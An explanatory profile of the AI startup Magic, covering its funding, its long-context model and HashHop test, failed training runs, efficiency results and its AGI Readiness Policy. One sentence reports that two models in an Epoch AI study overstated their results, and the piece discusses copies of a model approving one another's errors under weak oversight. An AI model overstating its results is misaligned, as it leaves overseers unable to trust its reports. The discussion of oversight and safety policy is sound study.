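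Steinberger had underestimated how long Magic would take to learn to train very large models. He expected it to be much faster than OpenAI, which by his reckoning took two years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by the time of the interview Magic had also needed about two years. He advised Huang to multiply his timelines by one and a half or two.

### Copies of a top researcher

The argument closest to Magic's stated purpose is that automated researchers could make AI safe. Steinberger says very few people are like Shazeer, but a company that had one on a computer could run a million copies, and "maybe alignment would just be solved". He immediately adds that he is simplifying a lot and being very idealistic. Magic made the same argument more soberly in an August 2024 statement quoted by PYMNTS, which said that automating AI research could "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone".

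But someone has to check the copies' work. If the original model has a flaw its makers haven't noticed, all million copies have it too, so they may approve one another's mistakes. Steinberger alluded to this problem when he offered to turn the interview into one about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. The copies would also speed up work on more powerful models, as he intends, so safety research would gain on the risks only if the copies helped it more than they helped that work.

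Two studies give his idea some support but also show a limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement by asking them to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

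Copies of a capable model therefore seem useful when a test can show whether a method has worked. They are much less useful for deciding which safety problems deserve attention, and a million of them would not help with that if they all had the same poor judgement.

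## Running Magic, 2024 to 2026

Steinberger was betting that Magic needed only enough money to build AGI, and in 2024 investors gave the company $437 million. NFDG Ventures, the fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, led a $117 million round in February. McKay reports in *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer* that CapitalG and Elad Gil also took part. Referring to GitHub Copilot, Gross asked in a remark quoted by Freethink how much a colleague would be worth if a copilot could bring in $10 billion.

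Magic announced the other $320 million in August, in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024). The new investors were Sequoia, the trading firm Jane Street, the software company Atlassian and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation had helped pay for ClimateScience. Friedman, Gross, Gil and CapitalG invested again.

Sources differ on the total raised. PYMNTS, citing Magic's post, reported $465 million the same day, which matches the sum of the announced rounds. An archived copy of the post gives $515 million. Magic probably corrected the figure after publication, but the announced rounds don't account for the extra $50 million. When Magic next described its work at length, in September 2026, it mentioned no new funding.

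Much of the money was for computers. Magic agreed with Google Cloud to build two supercomputers, Magic-G4 with Nvidia's H100 chips and Magic-G5 with the newer GB200s. Magic could expand the second to tens of thousands of chips over time. Google's parent company, which had invested in Magic through CapitalG, therefore also owned one of its main suppliers. At the time, Magic had 23 employees and 8,000 H100s.

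### A context window of 100 million tokens

In the August announcement, Magic also gave measurements for its main technical idea for the first time. A language model can learn information during training, which changes the network itself, or read it while working. The model's context window, measured in word fragments called tokens, limits how much text it can take into account at once. Magic wanted a window large enough for all of a company's code, documentation and software libraries, including private material that was not in any model's training data.

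Its new model, LTM-2-mini, had a window of 100 million tokens, equivalent to about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. Google's Gemini could take 2 million. (LTM stands for long-term memory.)

A standard transformer would be hard to run at that length because it stores a record of every token it has read. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each record takes about half a megabyte. A hundred million records take roughly 51 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 638 H100s for a single user. Magic reported that LTM-2-mini needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory, and that its method of consulting the context used about a thousandth as much computation per output token as Llama's. The computation comparison excludes the rest of the model's work, which stays the same at any context length.

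A large context window is useful only if the model can find information in it. The usual test was to hide an odd sentence in a long text, such as a line about two people having coffee in a novel about whales, and ask the model to repeat it. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that a model could pass by going through the text with "a little backpack", keeping whatever looked strange and forgetting the rest.

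Magic's own test, HashHop, removes that shortcut by replacing the text with a long list of pairs of random strings. After reading the list, the model has to complete a pair chosen at random. No pair stands out, so the model must store all of them. It can't abbreviate them either, because a random string of eight upper- and lower-case letters holds about 46 bits of information ($8 \times \log_2 52$), and losing any of it may mean a wrong answer.

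The "hop" is a chained look-up. One pair might link string A to string B, while another, millions of tokens away, links B to C. Given A, the model has to find B and then search the list again for C. Programs have the same structure, since a line of code may use a value that another file defines in terms of a third. In the easier version the model writes down each string along the way, but in the harder version it must go straight from A to C, doing both look-ups internally.

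When the model could write down the steps, it scored 100 per cent at up to 32 million tokens, for chains of up to six hops. It scored 95 per cent at 50 million tokens and between 85 and 95 per cent at 100 million. Without writing down the steps, it scored 80 per cent on two-hop chains at 100 million tokens, but it did worse on chains of three or more hops.

These are strong results for memory, but Magic got them by training its design on the random strings, and they involve no understanding of language or code. The evidence on code was much weaker. Magic's separate prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, made a calculator using a set of interface tools described only in its context. It also added a password-strength meter to the open-source program Documenso. SiliconANGLE (2024), however, credited both results to LTM-2-mini. Magic conceded that the prototype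 wasn't good enough at writing code and produced only "the occasional reasonable output".

Magic released only the HashHop test, which it put on GitHub. It did not release a model or a paper explaining how LTM-2-mini worked. According to *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*, outside developers later designed their own system that solved HashHop perfectly. Sonya Huang of Sequoia said Sequoia had invested because of Magic's results on the test.

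### Twenty people and no assistant

Steinberger told Huang that one of his biggest weaknesses, especially early on, had been "scaling the team effectively". A very small number of people did nearly all the work. He would once have said that five people should ideally work on the models, but by 2024 he thought the number was closer to 20, because the code and research ideas had matured enough to divide up. He didn't expect it ever to reach the hundreds.

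Steinberger gave two explanations for keeping Magic so small. The first was that Magic leaves out whole lines of work, such as video, that would each need another team. The second was that anyone who can make good use of 200 people is "just a better CEO than I am", though he said he would double the team any day if it made Magic twice as fast.

Steinberger expects researchers to understand the whole system. He finds it "kind of crazy" that many applicants can't explain how to build a language model or how to split one across many chips. He himself learns from the top down, starting with the problem and going as far into the hardware as the problem requires.

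Steinberger divides AI tools into useless ones, assistants that people have to micromanage, and colleagues that are more capable than their users and need only goals and occasional answers. He wants talking to Magic to feel like talking to his best engineer, who is almost always right and then writes the code. He said he was stubborn and didn't want to launch anything less, but added, "We will probably have to."

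As of September 2026, Steinberger had not released a product. Waiting rather than releasing a less capable one spared Magic's small team the work of supporting customers, but it also left the company without revenue from that product and without daily evidence of where its models failed.

### The failed training runs

In the August 2024 announcement, Magic said it was training a large LTM-2 model on its new supercomputer. Steinberger spoke to Huang as if Magic had largely learned to train very large models, but its worst difficulties were still to come.

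Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explained what had happened. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.) In late 2024 the company trained a small model designed for very long contexts, but its first attempts at larger runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". Magic doesn't name the large LTM-2 model, and it isn't clear whether the company ever finished it.

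The team went back to fundamentals, looking for bugs and making its computing systems faster and more stable. It also worked out how to adjust the training settings as models grew, and how to calculate with less precise numbers, which takes less computing power, without making the models worse. Magic's chart of its main models shows none between V2, in late 2024, and V3, in early 2026. V4 followed in July and V5 in September.

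Once training was stable, the team looked for ways to use computing power more efficiently. For every proposed change, it trained three models, the largest using about 100 times as much computing power as the smallest. It then fitted a curve to the results to estimate whether the change would still help at full size, and kept the change if so. Many ideas that improved tiny models didn't help big ones. Magic estimated that tens of small improvements together made V5 about 505 times as efficient as V2.

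### Matching DeepSeek with less computing power

To compare V5 with other companies' models, Magic needed a measure of how good a model is before any further training. Such models respond erratically to small changes in how someone words a question, so Magic measured how well they predict text they haven't seen. The unit is bits per byte:

$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

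Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes (in English, roughly one per letter). If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds one bit to the total, and if it gives one eighth, the token adds three. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable across models, which split text into tokens differently. At 0.202 bits per byte, a 1,000-byte piece of code totals 202 bits, about a fortieth of the 8,000 bits it takes up on disk.

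Magic also needed to estimate how much computation each model's training had taken. It used the standard approximation $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trained on. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and learning from the result takes about twice as much work again, so the total is $2 \times 3 = 6$ operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, this gives

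$$6 \times 48.85\ \text{billion} \times 33\ \text{trillion} \approx 9.67 \times 10^{24}$$

The formula leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another across a long text, which Magic says is less than half of the total for all these models.

The results for two sizes of V5, with two of the strongest downloadable models for comparison, were:

| | V5, smaller run | V5, larger run | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
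|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.58 × 10²³ | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 6.60 × 10²⁴ |
| Private code (bpb) | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| Research papers (bpb) | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Maths reasoning (bpb) | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 | 0.619 |

The smaller run cost about $0.5 million and matched DeepSeek on private code. It used about 61 times less computation than DeepSeek, though Magic puts the figure at 48, based on a curve fitted to its runs. The larger run cost about $4 million and beat all the downloadable models on all three tests. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's method would need more than $100 million to produce a model as good. These costs cover only the final runs, not salaries or the years of failed and experimental training that came before.

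A gap of 0.008 bits per byte is meaningful because the computation needed to improve on this measure rises quickly. Magic needed ten times as much computation to get from 0.202 to 0.194.

Magic took some care to keep the tests fair. It used code from its own private codebase and others it had bought from startups, and it removed test documents that closely resembled its training data. It couldn't check the test documents against its rivals' training data, so their models may have seen some of the research papers, which would improve their results. The choice of subjects does favour Magic, which concentrated on code and AI research and gave less priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

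The comparison also leaves out the strongest competitors, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release their models in this unfinished form. Magic estimates that two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's advantage over Kimi K2 on private code was 31 times, so its advantage over the newer two may be closer to 12 and 9 times, which would still be a large lead for a company of its size.

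To see whether V5's advantage in predicting text carried over to solving problems, Magic briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested it on 400 private competition problems. The larger model solved 72 per cent at the first attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 per cent, Kimi K3 solved 75 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them. V5 was still improving when the run ended, and the other models had presumably had far more reinforcement learning.

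The smaller V5 solved only 31 per cent, less than half of DeepSeek's score, even though it had predicted the maths solutions better than DeepSeek. Nemotron predicted them better than V5 but solved only 27 per cent. Good pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee a good finished model, and Magic has yet to show that it can do the later stages of training as efficiently. It says it will now train agents on long tasks and have them keep learning through their long context after release. In September it was still looking forward to "releasing the thing", and it does not appear to have done so by early December.

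### Steinberger's forecasts, two years on

Steinberger had expected the later stages to matter most. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that AI's main unsolved problem was reliability over long tasks of any kind, and that solving it would take inference-time compute, the computing power used while a model works on a problem. People think harder about some parts of an essay or a proof than others, and he wanted models to work similarly, using up to a million times the usual compute on a token that needed it. He called this "probably the last big problem".

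The simplest method is to try many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 50 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.5 per cent of the time, and a test that can recognise correct solutions will find it. Steinberger thought this was a decent start and that better methods would follow. He expected extra inference to be cheaper than extra training, and said he would rather spend $1 billion on pretraining and a little more on inference than $10 billion on pretraining.

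Steinberger was right about the direction, though he pointed out that game-playing programs had worked this way for years. Two weeks after Magic's August 2024 announcement, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Two years later, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). That is about a century of continuous work if all of them ran throughout. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Steinberger had guessed that an AGI built without further research breakthroughs might be unable to prove it.

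"Last" was too optimistic. Models can now put enormous effort into a well-defined problem but are less dependable when they have to find a good approach to an open-ended one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two strong models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Magic still lists basic problems in training agents for long tasks, including how to work out which of an agent's many actions led to its success. Pretraining, which Steinberger had not named as an obstacle, held up Magic for much of the two years.

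Steinberger's standard for code that nobody needs to check, a success rate above 99 per cent, was far beyond what AI could do in 2024, when agents could fix about 14 per cent of the real software faults in SWE-bench, a common test. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that doesn't mean it has reached his standard. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm later undid no larger a share of them than before. By that measure, the AI-assisted code was about as dependable as the firm's earlier work, which is impressive but doesn't show that anyone could safely stop reviewing it.

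Steinberger's boldest forecast was that AGI was "way less" than ten years away, which would mean it arrives by 2034. The forecast looks more reasonable now than when he made it, but informed opinion is still divided. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

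### The AGI Readiness Policy

Magic wrote in 2024 that people should treat sufficiently advanced AI with "the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry". Its AGI Readiness Policy sets out its specific commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces the main passages. The policy puts off most of the work until a model is good at programming. If a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add planned safeguards and a full system of tests for dangerous abilities to the policy before "substantial further model development" or a public release. If the tests aren't ready, it must halt development. If a later test shows that a danger has passed a "red line", Magic promises safety measures that could include pausing development until it has contained the danger. Its examples of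 safeguards for released models are training them to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their output.

The halt is a real commitment, but the policy leaves the tests and most of the safeguards for later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this to be common. They scored 12 companies' policies, including Magic's, against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 per cent. They also criticised companies for measuring risk relative to competitors, because standards could then slip across the industry. Magic similarly promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release if they exceed "the current frontier of coding performance", but a model could be dangerous without exceeding that frontier.

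V5 may already have passed the 50 per cent mark on LiveCodeBench. Magic gave no score for that test in September 2026, but V5 solves 72 per cent of hard competition maths problems and was designed mainly for code, so with similar training it would probably exceed the mark. If it has, the policy requires the full set of tests before Magic goes much further, and the company has said its next step is to scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks. It has promised an updated policy covering release conditions, safety requirements during reinforcement learning and its approach to alignment research.
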